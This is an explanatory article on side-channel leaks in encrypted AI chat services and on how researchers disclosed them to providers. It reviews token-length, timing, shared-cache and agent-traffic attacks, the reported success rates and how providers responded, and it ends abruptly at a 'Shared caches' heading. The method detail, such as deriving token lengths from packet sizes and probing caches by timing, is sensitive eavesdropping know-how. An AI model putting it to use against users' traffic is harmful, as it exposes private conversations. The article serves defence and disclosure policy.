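# Disclosing Side-Channel Leaks in AI Chat Services to Providers and Regulators

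## What does an encrypted AI chat reveal, and what does it mean to disclose a flaw?

AI chat services such as ChatGPT and Copilot answer typed questions with text from a large language model, a program that runs on a company's servers and sends its output to the user over the internet. Encryption prevents anyone who intercepts this traffic from reading the words, but they can still see the size and timing of each encrypted packet. Size and timing depend partly on what the model is writing, and researchers have shown since 2024 that these can reveal what a conversation is about.

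Security researchers call an unintended source of information like this a side channel. Traffic analysis uses the size, timing and direction of packets to work out what encrypted communication is about without decrypting it. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) used packet sizes to guess the text of an assistant's replies. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) used packet sizes and timing to guess the topic a user had asked about. Both teams reported their findings to AI companies that could act on them. Security researchers have a fairly settled routine for such reports, but it developed around a different kind of flaw.

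### From words to packet sizes

A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Weiss and colleagues give the example of "tokenize", which can split into "token" and "ize". A space usually belongs to the token after it, while a comma or full stop is usually its own token. The model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and uses the whole text to choose the next one.

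Large models generate text slowly enough for people to notice, so most services stream the answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is generated. Streaming creates the leak. A service that sent the whole reply in one piece would reveal little more than roughly how long the reply was and how long it took.

TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, does not hide a message's length unless an application uses its optional padding, which is meaningless data that disguises the true size. Rescorla (2026) acknowledges in *RFC 9846*, the current specification of TLS 1.3, that observers can learn useful information from the length and timing of encrypted packets. This is easiest when there are few possible messages to tell apart, as with a video server that holds a fixed set of films. TLS has no specific defence against this analysis. The RFC Editor, which publishes internet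 standards, issued RFC 9846 in July 2026 to replace the earlier TLS 1.3 specification.

Length survives encryption because of the kind of cipher involved. Some ciphers work on fixed blocks of, say, 16 bytes and round every message up to a whole number of blocks. Others, including ChaCha20 and AES-GCM, combine the data with a stream of random-looking bytes of exactly the same length. McDonald and Bar Or write the result as

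size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where the ciphertext is the encrypted message, the plaintext is the original, and C is a small constant overhead. Rounding up to 16 bytes would blur most of the differences between short tokens. Adding a constant blurs nothing, since an observer can subtract it.

Cloudflare's blog post *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives a worked example. Engineers at the company, which provides internet infrastructure and also hosts AI models, asked a model to "tell me something about portugal" and captured the streamed reply with Wireshark, a common tool for inspecting network traffic. The first packet was 95 bytes long and carried the token "Port". The second was 93 bytes long and carried "ug". The first packet was two bytes longer because "Port" has two more characters than "ug". The other 91 bytes in each packet (95 − 4 and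 93 − 2) are wrapping that has nothing to do with the text. An observer can measure that figure by opening an account and holding a few chats.

Some services instead resend the whole reply so far with each new token, so the observer subtracts each message's size from the next one's to get the same list. Others put several tokens in one packet. *NetEcho* (2025) explains that the observer then learns only the total length of the group.

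A list of token lengths is still far from a readable sentence. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about a rash. The assistant replies "I need more details about your rash", which produces the lengths 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1, the last being the full stop. ("Need" counts as five because its token includes the leading space.) Their example reconstruction reads "I need some details about your rash". "Some" and "more" are equally long, so the lengths alone don't show which is correct. The reconstruction gets one word wrong but still reveals the medical complaint.

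The number of possible sentences grows quickly with each unknown word. In "She has a ___ and a ___", the researchers count at least 880 four-letter nouns that could fill the first gap and 905 five-letter nouns that could fill the second, which gives nearly 800,000 grammatical sentences. They reduced the possibilities by training a language model on the typical phrasing of the assistant under attack. But Cloudflare points out that the attacker has no correct answer to check a guess against, and so cannot easily tell a near-perfect reconstruction from one that got only the conjunctions right.

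The user's question is better protected than the reply because it usually travels as a single message. But assistants often repeat the question before answering, and when they don't, the answer tends to make the question obvious.

### Who can watch, and what else leaks

Microsoft's blog post *Whisper Leak* (2025) lists three possible attackers: someone on the user's Wi-Fi router, someone elsewhere on the local network, and a state actor at the internet provider. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker more formally as a passive observer, who records the time, size and direction of every packet. This observer has no decryption keys, alters nothing, and has not broken into the user's device or the AI company's server.

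Eavesdropping takes only modest skill and access, and observers differ mainly in how much traffic they can collect. A stranger in a café sees a few people's traffic for an hour. An internet provider sees the traffic of all its subscribers, knows who they are, and can keep collecting for years. A government that can compel the provider can see the same traffic. McDonald and Bar Or worry most about governments, because in some countries merely discussing a subject such as political dissent is dangerous, and an observer there needs to learn only the topic.

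Encrypted chats can leak information through timing as well as packet size. McDonald and Bar Or describe 2024 work by Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr on speculative decoding, a shortcut that lets a service produce easily predicted tokens faster than surprising ones. The timing of the packets therefore reveals information about the text. They also describe a study by Tianchen Zhang, Gururaj Saileshwar and David Lie, who used the total time a reply takes. That time roughly tracks the number of tokens, which can depend on something private, such as the language a user wants a text translated into. Hiding the size of each packet doesn't prevent either of these timing leaks.

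The third source is a cache that several customers share. To save computation, some services keep the work they have done on one prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way or means nearly the same thing. This makes the response arrive noticeably sooner. In a 2024 attack that McDonald and Bar Or also summarise, Xinyao Zheng and colleagues sent guessed prompts to such a service and timed the responses. A fast response suggested that somebody else had already sent something similar.

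An attacker needs different access to exploit each of these sources. Reading sizes or packet timing requires observing network traffic somewhere between the user and the service. Probing a shared cache requires only an account on the same service, although in the attack by Zheng and colleagues, the attacker's requests also had to reach the same machine as the victim's. Someone probing a cache can be on another continent, and choosing a network carefully doesn't protect the victim. But each probe reaches the provider as a customer request, so the provider has a record it could search. The token-length attack and Whisper Leak rely on observing network traffic, which leaves no such record.

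### Three ways to disclose a flaw

ISO/IEC 29147, the International Organization for Standardization's standard on vulnerability disclosure, defines disclosure narrowly, as the act of first giving information about a vulnerability to a party that probably did not have it (ISO, 2020). The standard calls the person or organization that does this a reporter, and anyone can be one, including hobbyists, companies and governments. The vendor is the party responsible for fixing the problem, whether it makes a product or provides a service. A company that runs another firm's language model on its own servers is therefore a vendor too.

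A person reporting a flaw can tell only the vendor and let it decide whether to tell the public. This keeps the details from attackers, but it also gives the vendor little reason to hurry, and competitors with the same flaw may never find out.

At the other extreme, the reporter publishes everything at once, including a working attack method. Defenders of this approach argue that attackers may already know about the flaw, that users deserve the chance to protect themselves, and that a company cannot quietly shelve a problem everyone has read about. But publication also informs attackers who did not know, before any fix exists. This objection carries more weight when users have few ways to protect themselves. People can uninstall a vulnerable program from a laptop, but users whose chats leak have few options besides stopping their chats or moving to a better network.

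Coordinated disclosure falls between these. The reporter tells the vendor privately, the two agree on an embargo (a period during which neither goes public), and the reporter publishes when the fix is ready or the embargo ends. If several companies are involved, a neutral coordinator, such as a national response team, can pass the report to each of them. Many, including Microsoft, still use the older name "responsible disclosure", which is slightly loaded because it implies that anyone who publishes sooner is irresponsible. McDonald and Bar Or followed this route, first reporting in June 2025 and publishing that November.

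Coordinated disclosure depends on a real prospect of publication. If the embargo has no end date and the vendor stops replying, it becomes private reporting by default. Users face most of the drawbacks of immediate publication if the reporter loses patience and publishes too early. ISO's goals for disclosure include minimising the harm it causes and giving users enough information to judge their own risk. Most arguments about timing are about how to balance these two goals.

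### The usual steps

ISO splits the work of handling flaws between two standards that it intends companies to use together. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a company receives reports from outside and publishes information about fixes. ISO/IEC 30111, which ISO (2019) revised to match, covers the company's internal work between those two steps. A later technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5895, applies both standards to flaws that affect several companies. In it, ISO (2022) names six stages: preparation, receipt, verification, remediation development, release and post-release.

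Before any report arrives, the company publishes a policy that tells outsiders how to reach it. The only element ISO/IEC 29147 requires in this policy is a preferred means of contact. A disclosure timeline and a statement on legal matters are optional, so the policy can meet the standard without a deadline or a promise not to sue. ISO/IEC 30111 adds an internal policy for staff, which should include a target schedule for fixes and safeguards against early disclosure.

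The researcher then sends the report. ISO recommends a single entry point, typically an email address or a web form, run by a product security incident response team. That team acknowledges and tracks the report and stays in touch with the researcher.

Triage comes next. The response team finds the division responsible for the product and shares the details only with people who need them. Engineers check whether the problem is real and decide how urgent it is. Cloudflare's engineers checked by running a test notebook that Weiss and colleagues supplied. If the problem merits action, they develop a fix. ISO calls this remediation and defines it as a change that removes *or mitigates* the vulnerability, so a partial repair counts.

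Finally, the company releases the fix and publishes an advisory, a notice meant to help users reduce their risk. The elements ISO lists for an advisory include the affected products, the impact, the severity, the remedy and credit for the finder. The researcher's paper or talk normally appears at about the same time, once the embargo ends.

All of this is voluntary. ISO wrote the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 29147, which is still the published version, for vendors who choose to practise disclosure, and acknowledges in it that no single fixed process could suit every case. ISO is revising both 29147 and 30111. It registered the new version of 29147 in October 2025, with a scope that extends to anyone who practises vulnerability disclosure, and its working draft of 30111 likewise applies to anyone involved in handling vulnerabilities.

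### Why these leaks fit the process badly

The disclosure routine works best when one company has made a mistake in one product. McDonald and Bar Or trace Whisper Leak to a combination of ordinary choices: models generate text token by token, services stream it, and the encryption preserves its length. They found the weakness across many providers and describe it as a consequence of widely adopted practices, with no faulty line of code to correct. A researcher also cannot hand the problem to the maintainers of TLS, because Rescorla assigns responsibility for such leaks to the applications that run on top of it.

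That leaves many companies, each able to repair only its own service. When the first to finish publishes an advisory, it also describes the flaw in all the other services. A single chat can also involve several companies. Cloudflare, for instance, sells a gateway that relays requests to models at other providers, so a chat can pass through the systems of an app maker, a relay and a model host. Any of them might be able to fix the leak, or might assume that somebody else will. ISO considers coordination especially important when a flaw affects several vendors, but that is also when coordination is hardest to arrange.

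The fix has to happen on servers that users do not control. When Cloudflare changed its service, its customers were protected without having to install anything or know about the flaw, whereas a flaw in ordinary software can remain for years on machines that nobody updates. But until a company acts, its users can only work around the problem. Microsoft suggests that they avoid sensitive topics on untrusted networks, switch to providers that have a fix, use models without streaming, or add a VPN, which carries their traffic through an encrypted tunnel. The VPN mostly changes who can watch the traffic, since its operator now handles it. An advisory can warn users, but they have no update to install, and if their provider declines to fix the flaw, their main remedy is to switch to another one.

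Victims also have no way of noticing the attack. A passive observer only copies passing packets, so the chat looks normal to the user and the provider logs an ordinary request. Cloudflare reported that it had seen no malicious use of the token-length attack, only the researchers' own tests. The report is credible, but it is weak evidence that nobody was using the attack, because a company in Cloudflare's position would see nothing even if someone were. Security teams often give priority to flaws that attackers are already using, but they cannot reliably tell whether this is one of them. A fix also doesn't protect chats that someone has already recorded, because the recording preserves the packet sizes and times, and whoever holds it can try again when better methods are available.

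## How much can an eavesdropper learn?

A provider that receives a report of a traffic leak has to judge it mainly on laboratory results, because an eavesdropper on the network leaves nothing in the provider's logs. Most of those results are percentages, which may measure how closely a guessed sentence resembles the real one, how often a classifier picks the right topic from a short list, or what share of the chats it flags are about the subject of interest. A high score on one of these measures doesn't imply a high score on another.

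### Guessing the words

Weiss and colleagues tested their attack on 10,000 replies from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It accurately reconstructed the first segment, usually the opening sentence, of 27% of replies and inferred that segment's topic for 53%. Over whole replies, the rates were about 9% and 38%. The paper's abstract describes the first-segment figures as percentages of responses, and other researchers have repeated them in that form, for example in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unapproved AI agents on their machines. Opening sentences are easier to reconstruct because assistants tend to start with stock phrases. They are also often the most revealing part of the reply.

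The team scored each reconstruction from −1 to 1 by how similar its meaning was to the original. They asked 100 people whether reconstructed sentences captured the content or topic of the originals. Most said yes when the score was above roughly 0.5, so the team counted anything higher as a success. This threshold is fairly lenient: one reconstruction of "Alcohol consumption can have a harmful effect on liver function" replaced "liver function" with "sleep patterns", which has the same word lengths, and still scored 0.66. An eavesdropper would learn that the chat concerned alcohol and health, but would get the health problem wrong. The team called a reconstruction accurate only if it scored above 0.9. About 13% of opening sentences matched the original character for character.

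Those tests used clean lists of token lengths. On traffic from live services, the topic rate for opening sentences ranged from 18% on OpenAI's API, the interface that other companies' software uses, to 53% on its GPT marketplace. The rate was 38% for ChatGPT in a browser and 41% for Microsoft's Copilot. When the team used prompts on topics missing from their training data, the success rate fell from 53% to 28%. All these figures predate the providers' responses to the disclosure.

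*NetEcho* went further in 2025 and tried to recover the user's question as well as the reply. It combined recorded example chats with language models that draft a guess and then revise it. On medical and legal applications, it reported recovering about 70% of the information in each conversation. That figure averages four scores: 65% for replies and 80% for prompts in the medical data, and 80% for replies and 55% for prompts in the legal data. The scores cover characters, phrases and meaning, so 70% doesn't mean that an eavesdropper recovers 70% of the words. The paper also reports an average success rate of 95%, but it counts a recovered text as a success if its meaning is at least 50% similar to the original.

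The *NetEcho* attacker also starts with a lot of knowledge. They know which model the victim is using and can send questions to the same application. The researchers built their medical prompts from structured records, and each prompt asked the model to pick the disease on a list that best fit some symptoms. Prompts that follow a common pattern are probably easier to recover than free conversation. But a real symptom checker asks its users for much the same information every time, so this may be a fair test of that kind of product but a poor guide to ordinary chat.

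As an intermediate step, the researchers measured how often they could tell from traffic alone which of ten topics a conversation was about. For DeepSeek's chatbot, accuracy was 98% on medical data and 93% on legal data. For the GPT-4o API, it was 73% and 81%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

### Recognising the topic

An eavesdropper can learn the subject of a chat without reading its words. Carlini and Nasr (*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, 2024) did this using the timing leak that speculative decoding and similar shortcuts create. By April 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was twice as fast on their easy prompts as on their hard ones.

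They then tested ChatGPT's website with 40 questions, some medical and some about programming, and repeated each one 20 times. Using packet timing and size, a small neural network told the two topics apart with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o, where guessing would score 50%. About 49% of the time, it also identified which of ten languages a story was written in. These leaks came from a commercial product. But the topic test was easier than real eavesdropping, because medical advice and code look very different and an eavesdropper will rarely know that a chat must be about one or the other.

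Later work on speculative decoding used longer lists. *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, whose abstract Bruce Schneier reproduces in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026), reports attacks that identified which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. They were right more than 75% of the time when the model's output had little randomness. With more randomness, accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6% depending on the type of speculative decoding, compared with 2% for guessing. The tests used research prototypes and vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks in language models, describes attacks on shared caches that can recover the exact text of how other users' prompts begin, and potentially entire prompts.

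For Whisper Leak, McDonald and Bar Or tried to pick out chats about one subject from a stream of chats about everything else, a task closer to surveillance. They used a language model to help write 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each phrasing 100 times. For background, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They did this with 28 models and trained separate classifiers for each. They kept 20 of the 100 phrasings out of training, so the classifier had to recognise new wordings, though of essentially the same question.

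McDonald and Bar Or scored the results by AUPRC, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged chats that are truly on the target topic, and recall is the share of target chats that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and they put guessing at 50%. They count 17 of the 28 models above 98%, but their results table shows only 13 at 98% or higher and 17 above 97%. This discrepancy barely affects the overall finding. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%), but these models still leaked information. Most of the leak came from packet sizes. For Mistral Large, one type of classifier scored 100.0% using sizes alone and 64.3% using timing alone.

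The experiment tests for a single question rather than a whole "topic." Many of the target phrasings are nearly identical, such as "Is money laundering a crime?" and "Hey, is money laundering illegal?", and the background includes questions about rainbows and coding bootcamps. The results show that replies to this question look different from replies to questions in general, but not that a classifier could tell a question about money laundering from one about tax evasion or insider trading. A government looking for dissidents would face the same difficulty, because plenty of people ask about elections and protests for school essays.

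### One target among 10,000 chats

The most alarming Whisper Leak result is a projection of how well an eavesdropper could detect a rare topic. Microsoft's blog post describes an eavesdropper who monitors 10,000 random conversations, only one of which is about the sensitive topic. For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or project 100% precision, or "no false alarms" in Microsoft's words, at recall levels from 5% to 20%. For eight of those models, they project the same precision at 50% recall.

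No test contained 10,000 background chats for every target. McDonald and Bar Or measured how often the classifier raised a false alarm in a much smaller test and scaled up the result:

precision = recall / (recall + 10,000 × false-alarm rate)

Precision here depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. If the classifier wrongly flags one background chat in a thousand, it produces ten false alarms for every target in the stream, and it also misses most of the targets. The number of background chats in the test therefore matters a great deal.

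Each test very probably used about 2,340 background chats, though McDonald and Bar Or don't state the number. They say they held out 20% of the target phrasings for testing and assigned "all negative control samples" to training and validation, which taken literally would leave no background chats to test on. But their results suggest they also held out 20% of the 11,716 background chats, or about 2,343. For four models, the projected precision at 50% recall is 10.5%, which is what the formula gives for one false alarm in about 2,340 background chats. Other models' figures of 3.8% and 2.8% fit three and four false alarms in the same number. The 50% score for guessing also supports this estimate, because it implies roughly as many background chats as target chats, and the test had 2,000 target chats (20 phrasings sent 100 times each).

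Zero false alarms in 2,343 chats is a good result, but the true rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN). This falls to 5% when pN is about 3, so a test with no false alarms rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/N. The table applies this rule to the Whisper Leak scenario, and its last two rows show how large such a test would have to be to support a stronger claim. The calculation does not come from McDonald and Bar Or.

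| Background chats tested, with no false alarms | False alarms per 10,000 chats still possible | Lowest precision at 20% recall | Lowest precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,343 (probable size of the test) | 12.8 | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 11,716 (every background question) | 2.6 | 7% | 16% |
| 150,000 | 0.2 | 50% | 71% |
| 1,350,000 | 0.02 | 90% | 96% |

The second row is a generous reading. McDonald and Bar Or ran five trials with different random splits, so in total they tested more than 2,343 different background questions, but at most the 11,716 in the whole collection. Even if they tested all 11,716, precision at 20% recall could be as low as 7%.

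The small test also explains why almost all the published precision figures are either very high or very low. At 20% recall, a single false alarm lowers a classifier's precision from 100% to about 4.5%. Precision for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku falls from 100% at 5% recall to 2.3% at 10% recall, and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro it falls from 100% to 4.0% over the same step. The difference between models that look highly exposed to eavesdropping and models that look nearly safe is one or two wrongly flagged Quora questions.

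The 1.5% precision figure is the lowest the data allow, not necessarily the likely one. Eight models had no false alarms even at 50% recall, which suggests that the true figure for some services is a good deal higher. McDonald and Bar Or write that "conservative interpretation is warranted", because they extrapolate from their test set to a far more extreme imbalance. Microsoft's blog post likewise calls the precision figures projections, limited by the volume and diversity of the data. McDonald and Bar Or think the consistency across models suggests a genuine risk. That consistency is some evidence, but the tests all used the same target question and the same pool of background questions, so a weakness in that material could affect all the results.

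Even at the highest false-alarm rate that the smaller test allows, the classifier would be useful to some eavesdroppers. If five of 50,000 chats were about the target topic, a classifier with 20% recall would flag one real target and about 64 other people at that rate. A police force with other information about those 65 people might be satisfied with a list that short, though the 64 flagged by mistake would have reason to object. The evidence therefore supports treating Whisper Leak as a possible screening tool, but not the claim that it produces no false alarms.

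### Agents, reasoning models and voice

Whisper Leak used single questions and answers. People increasingly use agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps with tools such as web search. Agents produce more varied traffic. An agent making a diagram, for instance, sends a description, pauses while an outside service does the drawing, and then triggers a few more requests.

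Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, trained a classifier to recognise 50 specialised agents from such patterns. It reached an F1 score of 0.866, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect. The score stayed above 0.80 when the test included agents the classifier had never seen. Because a person's choice of agents can reveal something about them, the team also tried to infer occupations from the agents people used over time. For 3,306 simulated users, the correct one of 12 occupational groups was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 58.9% when the researchers added occupations that have less to do with AI. For 49 real participants, it was 69.1%, based on which agents they preferred to use. This result supports the simulation, but the group was small.

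Running an agent on one's own computer does not necessarily prevent leaks. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied agents that search the web and write up their findings. Such an agent visits 70 to 140 websites for one query, in a quick burst unlike human browsing. From the names of the sites and the timing of the visits, the researchers recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts, by a similarity measure they designed. Over several sessions, they inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits. The attack still worked with 40% of the traffic trace hidden, but it assumes that the user has no VPN and does not encrypt DNS lookups, which find the addresses of websites. Because the leak comes from the agent's web visits rather than from token lengths, a model provider could not fix it by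 changing how it streams text.

In the largest 2026 study of the subject, Pouryousef and colleagues recorded 60,000 chats with ten models, using 60 prompts in six categories such as summarising, coding and mathematical reasoning. They identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the category with 76.7%. Accuracy for the category fell to 67.4%, against 16.7% for guessing, in a stricter test that ignored the user's side of the traffic and used only prompts that were new to the classifier. They also recorded more than 2,800 runs by teams of agents and identified which of ten kinds of task a team was doing with up to 90.7% accuracy, or between 66.5% and 78% when they used only one agent's traffic. These results confirm that encrypted AI traffic leaks a lot of information. They don't replicate Whisper Leak's precision result, because labels such as "coding" and "contract analysis" are much broader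 than a question about money laundering. The researchers also ran all the models on their own server, so the results are weak evidence about any particular commercial service.

An attacker who can tamper with an agent may be able to make its encrypted traffic leak more information than it normally would. *SkillWatermark* (2026) describes an active attack that does this.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do not look any safer than other models. The Whisper Leak classifiers scored about 99% or higher against OpenAI's o1-mini and two hosted versions of DeepSeek-R1. *SkillWatermark* notes that traffic patterns alone don't show an eavesdropper where the reasoning stops and the answer begins, but the Whisper Leak classifiers evidently didn't need that information.

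None of these studies tested spoken conversations with an AI model. Carlini and Nasr cite older research on encrypted internet calls in which traffic analysis revealed the language being spoken and even particular phrases. AI voice services could have a similar weakness, but they may package sound differently, so researchers would need to test them.

### Outside the laboratory

Real traffic is messier than any of these datasets. A household's connection carries video, games, software updates and perhaps several chats at once, but Pouryousef and colleagues assume that the eavesdropper can already separate one interaction from the next. They also assume that every chat belongs to one of the categories the classifier has learned, whereas real users can ask about anything. They acknowledge that good laboratory results in earlier research on identifying websites from encrypted traffic did not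 always carry over to real conditions. Their own results on agents also depended on familiar conditions, with accuracy falling from 83% to 52% when the agents coordinated in a different pattern from the one in the training data.

A trained classifier can also stop working when the service changes. Carlini and Nasr trained classifiers on one day and reused them for a month. The attack kept working on Claude models but slowly got worse on GPT-4. On GPT-3.5 it worked well until, after about a month, it suddenly did no better than guessing, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. An eavesdropper can collect new examples and retrain, but has to notice the change first. *Detecting Shadow AI* lists other practical difficulties: needing a capture point on the network path, needing separate trained models for each agent and provider, and getting only a probability as an answer.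 These difficulties would deter a casual eavesdropper in a café more than a national intelligence agency.

Other conditions, such as more training data and longer conversations, favour the eavesdropper. McDonald and Bar Or collected a larger set of 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service, and all their classifiers improved as they added training data. They call their main results a lower bound on what an attacker could do, which seems too strong because they also expect varied traffic and network noise to reduce performance. They did not test multi-turn conversations. Carlini and Nasr did, on open-source systems, and their success at distinguishing medical from coding conversations grew considerably with the number of turns, reaching 89.5% to 99.8% after ten messages.

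Watching the same person repeatedly could matter most. If the false-alarm rate is as high as the smaller Whisper Leak test allows, 12.8 per 10,000 chats, and false alarms are independent, the chance that two innocent chats both trigger one is about 1.6 in a million. At 20% recall, a user who asks the target question twice has a 4% chance of triggering the classifier both times. With one such user for every 10,000 others, about 70% of the people with two flagged chats would be real targets, compared with 1.5% of the chats flagged once. McDonald and Bar Or did not make this calculation either, although they do expect repeated observation to increase confidence. False alarms are probably not independent, since a compliance officer who asks about banking rules every day could set off the same one repeatedly. Still, an internet provider that can follow one subscriber for months is in a much stronger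 position than the single-chat results suggest.

None of the studies reports that anyone has used such an attack against real users. Researchers carried out all the demonstrations, mostly on chats they had generated themselves. Microsoft nevertheless considers Whisper Leak a practical threat, and an attack this hard to detect could easily go unreported.

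## What happened when researchers reported these leaks?

Between January 2024 and November 2025, researchers reported at least five leaks of this kind to AI companies. Three involve network traffic (token lengths, speculative decoding and Whisper Leak), and two involve caches that several customers share. In studying shared caches, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested companies that run models, and Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested a company that relays requests to such companies. Some companies patched their services within a month, while others never replied.

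| Leak | Researchers | Companies first told | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of speculative decoding | Carlini and Nasr | January 2024 (OpenAI), April 2024 (Anthropic) | October 2024 |
| Token lengths | Weiss and colleagues | About 1 February 2024 | 14 March 2024 |
| Caches shared between a provider's customers | Gu and colleagues | October 2024 | February 2025 |
| Whisper Leak | McDonald and Bar Or | June 2025 | November 2025 |
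| Caches shared through a gateway | Fahey | 14 November 2025 | May 2026 |

### The token-length attack

Weiss and colleagues sent their reports at about the time they submitted their paper to a security conference. They contacted all 13 companies whose chat services they had examined, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and Notion. They used bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, or other confidential channels. They also told Cloudflare, which was not one of the 13.

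The researchers write in the main text of their paper that the companies acknowledged the flaw and patched their systems within a month, but a footnote says that Anthropic, Perplexity, Writesonic and CKSource did not respond to repeated messages over six weeks. These four had still not answered when the attack became public, six weeks after the first reports. OpenAI, Cloudflare and Quora paid bounties, and Microsoft and Notion credited the researchers through their programmes. Several companies asked for advice on a fix, and the researchers told them whether their defences worked.

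Cloudflare published a detailed account of how it handled the report. Its systems engineers, security engineers and product managers held a call with the researchers, who presented their findings and answered questions. The researchers' test notebook worked on its own examples, but when Cloudflare tried other responses and other models, the accuracy "varied immensely". Cloudflare still decided that "the paper has merit, and the risks are not negligible", and added padding to Workers AI, the service on which it hosts models. It then did the same for AI Gateway, its relay to other companies' models, which gave the gateway's customers some protection even if the company running the model had done nothing.

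The researchers went public on 14 March through the technology news site Ars Technica, and Cloudflare published its account in parallel. Weiss and colleagues write that they first confirmed with the companies that the fixes were in place. But the Ars Technica article, which Ben-Gurion University republished, quotes an email from Yisroel Mirsky, one of the team: "Currently, anybody can read private chats sent from ChatGPT and other services". Mirsky may have written it before OpenAI's patch. Cloudflare and Ars Technica gave success rates of 29% for reconstructing replies and 55% for inferring their topics, while the conference paper that August gave 27% and 53%.

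### Patched in the browser, open in the API

In 2025, the year after OpenAI paid a bounty for the token-length report, McDonald and Bar Or found its models leaking information through packet sizes. A likely explanation comes from *NetEcho*, which reports that OpenAI and some other companies padded their web chatbots' traffic but not their APIs' traffic. The APIs already packed several tokens into each encrypted packet, which made the token-length attack ineffective.

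This was a weak reason not to change the APIs. Weiss and colleagues had already attacked OpenAI's API with some success, though less than against its website, and McDonald and Bar Or collected all their Whisper Leak data through APIs. They also estimated that OpenAI's API sent about one token per message. That doesn't match the description in *NetEcho*, so OpenAI may have changed how it grouped tokens between the two sets of measurements.

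Microsoft also had to deal with the problem twice, in different products. Weiss and colleagues had tested Microsoft's chat assistant, Copilot. The fix Microsoft deployed in October 2025 covered models on Azure, the cloud service it sells to other businesses.

*NetEcho* examined seven common ways of building an AI application and found full defences in only one. The researchers think most developers who build on another company's model cannot add padding themselves, because they would have to change the streaming format. So when a company says it has patched a leak, the patch may protect its own website but not the many applications that use its models.

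Carlini and Nasr wrote in their paper that all services had patched the token-length leak. This was an overstatement, given the four companies that never answered and the APIs that remained unpadded. Their own attack used timing, so it still worked after the patches. They had told OpenAI about it in January 2024, shortly before Weiss and colleagues sent their report, and they told Anthropic in April. Both researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which competes with OpenAI and Anthropic. Their one-sentence disclosure statement gives these dates but not the companies' responses.

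The introduction to *NetEcho* does not mention whether its researchers reported the leak to OpenAI or DeepSeek, whose models they attacked. They may still have disclosed it, since researchers often describe disclosures elsewhere in a paper.

### Whisper Leak

Work on Whisper Leak began in January 2025, Bar Or said that December on Microsoft's threat intelligence podcast. According to McDonald, collecting one training set for a single provider took about a week on a virtual machine.

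McDonald and Bar Or started notifying companies in June, with help from the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles vulnerability reports for Microsoft. They supplied detailed technical descriptions, and demonstrations to companies that asked for them. OpenAI and xAI fixed the leak in August and Mistral in September. Microsoft, the researchers' employer, rated the risk as moderate and deployed its fix in October. Other providers declined to make changes, "citing various rationales", and several did not respond to repeated follow-ups. When McDonald and Bar Or published in November, they did not name these companies or report the reasons some gave for declining.

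The researchers credit their disclosures for the padding that OpenAI and Microsoft added. The dates make this plausible, but OpenAI and Mistral may never have confirmed it. On a podcast, Bar Or began to describe the two companies' new padding fields as a response to the research, then interrupted himself: "Well, I don't think they actually said that." For OpenAI's change, the Whisper Leak paper cites an update to the company's Python library titled "Adds gpt-5 and new api features", which doesn't mention the security fix it included.

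It is also unclear how many companies the researchers told. They write that they notified "28 LLM providers", but their results cover 28 *models* from 11 providers. They may have confused the two numbers. The podcast's host made that mistake when she referred to "those 28 providers that you tested", and neither guest corrected her. But McDonald and Bar Or thank Meta, which is not one of the 11, for its help in addressing the findings, so they contacted at least one company whose service they had not tested.

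The four named fixes amount to one in seven if the researchers told 28 companies, or one in three if they told only the 11 and Meta. Both figures could be too low, because the researchers also thank "additional vendors" without saying what those companies did.

McDonald and Bar Or call the responses "mixed". In its blog post about the same research, Microsoft describes "successful collaboration" and an "industry-wide response" that shows the industry's commitment to privacy. The post names the same four companies but leaves out the refusals and the silence. "Mixed" fits the evidence better, since four companies don't make up the whole industry. The post is accurate about the fixes it lists, but a reader could easily conclude that the problem was almost solved.

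Press coverage differed in the same way. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* followed the blog post and reported that major chatbot providers had rolled out defences, but did not mention any refusals. Live Science's *Popular AI chatbots have an alarming encryption flaw* drew on the paper and reported that some providers had declined to act.

In *Microsoft details Whisper Leak that reveals AI chat topics*, the news aggregator Particle News lists Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division AWS, Google and DeepSeek among the companies without fixes, and attributes this to Microsoft's researchers. Neither the paper nor the blog post identifies the companies without fixes, so the list needs confirmation from the researchers or the companies. Even if the list was accurate at the time, the four companies were not equally exposed. For example, Google's Gemini models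 already sent text in large groups of tokens, and the attack worked less well on them than on most other models.

### Shared caches

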